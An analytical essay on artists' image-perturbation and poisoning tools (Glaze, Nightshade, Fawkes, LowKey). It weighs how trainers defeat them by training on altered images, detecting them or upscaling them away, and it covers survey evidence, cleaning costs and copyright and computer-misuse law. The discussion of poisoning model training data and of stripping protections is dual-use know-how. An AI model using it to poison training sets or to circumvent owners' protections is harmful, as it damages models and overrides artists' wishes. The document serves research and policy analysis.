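One countermeasure is to train on the tool's output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photographs of 265 people and trained a model to identify the same person in the altered and unaltered versions. The model then recognised other people who used the tools as accurately as it recognised everyone else. The trainer has to be able to run the tool but doesn't need to see its code. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used the photographs to train a detector, which caught 99.8% of altered images. LightShed later used a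 similar approach against Nightshade. A tool that added secret randomness for each user might prevent this, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing one as an open problem.

The other countermeasure is to wait for a better model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only the model it was computed on. Version 1.0, from April 2021, also worked on several older models, but failed against MagFace, a newer face-recognition model, and against a version of CLIP adapted to faces. LowKey defeated MagFace but not the adapted CLIP.

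This is weaker evidence that waiting works than it seems, because MagFace and CLIP were both public before Fawkes 1.0. The failures show that a perturbation may not carry over to a different model, whether or not that model is newer. In a separate test on pictures of ordinary objects, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues examined the effect of time more directly. They computed perturbations against four models available in 2015 and tested the altered pictures on later ones.

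| Model | Year | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | 2019 | 81% | 34% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The improvement was uneven, and even the 2020 model lost 26 percentage points. But it still labelled most of the pictures correctly, although nobody had trained it to resist these perturbations.

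Better tools can't easily protect people who have already used an older one. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted when it had altered all of a person's photographs. When an older version had altered half of them, the error rate was 6%.

Resistance need not make a trainer's system less accurate either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the most accurate model first and used a more resistant one only when the first was unsure. Fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs needed both models, and overall accuracy did not fall.

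### Where the timing argument is weaker

The argument assumes that copies of the altered pictures survive, that the trainer can choose and test its method later, and that the pictures are still useful by then. The first assumption is usually safe. Hönig and colleagues point out that an internet archive may still hold the old version of a picture even if the artist replaces it with a better-protected one.

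The third point applies better to faces than to art. A model trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30, but an artist's style often changes over a career. Protection that lasted three years could also cover the period in which an imitator would take the most commissions. Hönig and colleagues reply that attackers did not have to wait to defeat Glaze and Mist, because the most successful attacks they tested used techniques older than the tools.

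Waiting also matters less with Nightshade, because a company building a base model can do without the poisoned pictures. Moving second helps only a trainer who uses the advantage. A hurried team that trains on scraped images without filtering them could damage its model, and a countermeasure discovered a year later would not undo the damage. A hobbyist who doesn't know that an artist uses Glaze may get poor results and give up.

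An artist can't count on the person training a model to be careless, though. An ordinary fine-tuning script was enough to weaken Glaze 1.1.1, and Nasyrov and colleagues found that Glaze 2.1 was significantly vulnerable to the kinds of processing that social media sites apply to uploads. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that a model may learn to resist a tool by accident, because many people have both altered and unaltered pictures online.

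The protector is at a disadvantage because they have to commit first. By contrast, someone who wears patterned glasses to confuse an already installed camera moves second, and can change the pattern when the camera's software changes.

### False confidence or useful imperfection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a breakable tool can leave people worse off than no tool. Someone who would have kept their photographs offline may post them because they trust the perturbation. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about art and conclude that no protection is preferable to an insecure tool.

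The Glaze team rejects this in its reply, comparing Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are valuable although attackers sometimes get past them. It says most or all artists understand that protection is a continuing battle, and that they will update their tools and treat their pictures again. Shawn Shan told ABC News (*Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*) that the tools are "far from future-proof", but that most people still use imperfect firewalls because they stop many attacks.

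The comparison with spam filters is only partly right, because an update to Glaze protects only new pictures. An imitator can still train on pictures published earlier, whereas a spam filter's past failures usually do little lasting harm. Glaze is more like encryption, since an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages and store them until someone breaks the cipher. The Glaze team argues more convincingly that artists suffer harm every day, and that a tool can prevent some of it before someone defeats it.

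The disagreement depends on how much a tool cuts the risk of being copied and how many of its users would otherwise have kept their work offline. Suppose 100 artists use a tool, 20 of them would otherwise have stayed offline, and imitators copy one in ten artists who publish unprotected work. Without the tool, 80 artists publish and eight are copied. With it, all 100 publish, so the number of victims falls only if the tool cuts each artist's risk by more than a fifth, from 10% to below 8%. In general, a tool reduces the number of victims if the percentage cut in risk is larger than the percentage of users who would otherwise have stayed offline.

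This leaves out what artists gain from publishing, which can be a lot. Shan (2023), summarising a study of more than 1,200 artists, said that artists either stop promoting their art online or risk mimicry. If artists know how large the risk is, they may reasonably accept some of it in return for commissions.

### What artists believe about the tools

The surveys suggest that many artists use measures they don't fully trust. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 83% had taken some action against AI. Of those, 71% used Glaze, or about 59% of the whole sample. Artists also commonly shared less work online and posted lower-resolution pictures, so some probably use Glaze alongside these precautions rather than in place of them.

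In the survey, 77% of the artists who had not heard of robots.txt before doubted that AI companies would respect it. Yet 47% of all the artists had adopted it or were interested in doing so. This supports the Glaze team's view that artists will accept imperfect protection. The sample may favour that view, however, because two of the researchers also developed Glaze and the team recruited through artists' own networks. The argument about false confidence depends on whether artists have published work only because of Glaze, which the survey did not cover.

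There is little other evidence. Some respondents to a survey by Queen Mary University of London doubted whether measures such as Glaze and Nightshade work. In *How "protected" are we?*, a post on an art forum, an artist uploaded a sketch treated with Glaze to ChatGPT, expecting the treatment to stop ChatGPT from copying the style. Glaze's published tests covered a different case, in which a model is fine-tuned on many pictures by one artist. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), which surveyed 378 professionals, describes the acceptance and use of Glaze and Nightshade as "understudied".

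An artist who knows that a tool is imperfect still can't tell whether it protects a particular picture. When Kang and colleagues used a tool's average score to predict which artworks were protected, 19.2% of those that passed the check fell short on one measure of style similarity. A full trial imitation reduced this to 9.5%, but requires a suitable graphics card. Their automatic predictor reached 12.8% with about an eighth of the computing. If tools warned artists when a picture was likely to be poorly protected, that would answer much of the criticism, since the harm comes from misplaced trust. Hanna Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, told the University of Cambridge that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk".

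### What the download figures measure

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The project page for LightShed put combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million in 2025. These figures show strong demand, but not how many pictures people have poisoned.

The 8.8 million combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade don't show how many poisoned pictures were published. One artist may download several versions, another may try the program once and find it too slow, and WebGlaze users need no download. If one download in a hundred led to ten published pictures, the total would be 880,000. If every download led to 100 pictures, it would be 880 million. Some of those pictures would come from Glaze, which is poorly suited to poisoning models, and filters would keep many Nightshade pictures out of a training set.

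Popularity is also weak evidence of effectiveness. According to BGR, Fawkes had passed 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and 840,000 by May 2022, although Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had published their results between those dates.

### The price of ignoring an owner

Nightshade's developers hope to make unlicensed scraping more expensive than paying for a licence. A trainer who finds a poisoned picture can license it, clean it, use it as it is or leave it out. Licensing makes sense only if it costs less than cleaning the picture, less than the expected damage from using it as it is, and less than the picture is worth to the trainer. The cost of cleaning therefore limits how much a perturbation can add to an artist's bargaining power.

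That limit is low. If a graphics card costs $2 an hour to rent, noisy upscaling costs about 12 cents per picture, and running a detector that checks 100 pictures a second costs about $6 per million pictures. Few illustrators would sell a licence for 12 cents. Unreliable cleaning raises the trainer's cost, because a failed training run costs far more than the cleaning. But a company worried about that risk can usually leave the picture out.

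If AI developers leave protected work out of their training data, that suits an owner who wants no part in AI training, but not one who hopes to be paid. Someone who wants to imitate a particular artist needs that artist's pictures, but removing the protection from a set of 18 costs only about $2.

The burden of protection falls on individual artists, who must spend computing time on every picture, accept visible marks and repeat the work when a new version appears. Most would not have the computing power to find the best setting by trial and error. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, testing every combination of method and strength on one artwork took about 72 times as much computing as a single fine-tuning run.

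Each artist who uses Nightshade also gets only a small share of its benefits. An artist who poisons five pictures of dogs bears the whole burden of doing so, while any deterrence helps every owner, including those who did nothing. Glaze, when it works, benefits the person who uses it, so its use may be easier to sustain.

Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites and found that most large AI companies respected robots.txt, but this doesn't show that poison changed the companies' behaviour. The main exception among crawlers that collect training data was Bytespider, run by ByteDance. In August 2023, five months before Nightshade's release, OpenAI had already announced its crawler, which site owners can block through robots.txt. Nightshade may still matter against trainers who ignore robots.txt, but they are also the least likely to discard a picture they can clean.

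Licences have gone mainly to owners with a lot of material and control over access to it. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's crawler, and many of these sites belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals, including Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. An individual illustrator has much less to offer and often can't block crawlers. Of the eight hosting services artists used most, only the paid version of Wix let them edit robots.txt freely. Squarespace offered a setting to refuse AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on. A perturbation at least stays with the picture wherever the artist posts it.

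### Removing a perturbation, and publishing one

Copyright protects particular works, not an artist's style, so it offers little help against an imitation that copies only style. But many countries forbid people to circumvent technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and removing a perturbation might count as circumvention.

In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act bans circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". A perturbation fits this description poorly because anyone can still open and view the picture. For measures that restrict copying instead of access, the section bans supplying circumvention tools but not circumvention itself.

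The European Union's 2001 copyright directive gives owners a better argument. It covers technology designed to restrict acts that the owner has not authorised, and its examples include "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work". A perturbation transforms the work, but the directive protects only effective measures. A perturbed picture is as easy to copy as before, though the copy is less useful for training, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

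An explicit refusal probably has a firmer legal basis in Europe than a hidden perturbation. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right, which for online material requires a machine-readable notice. It is doubtful that a perturbation would count as one. Liu and colleagues report that a draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act required signatories to follow robots.txt. Five artists in their survey thought a mechanism for blocking crawlers could help them legally, for example as evidence in court.

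Publishing poisoned files could in principle make the protector liable. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits code or information and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data or a program. An artist who posts a treated picture on their own site has a good defence, because the company chose to collect it, perhaps against the artist's stated wishes. The risk is greater for someone who submits poisoned files to a dataset while presenting them as clean, or who announces that they want to damage a particular company's model. Contracts may matter more in practice, since an illustrator who sells pictures to a stock library that licenses them for AI training could be in breach for supplying poisoned files, even if the files never damage a model.
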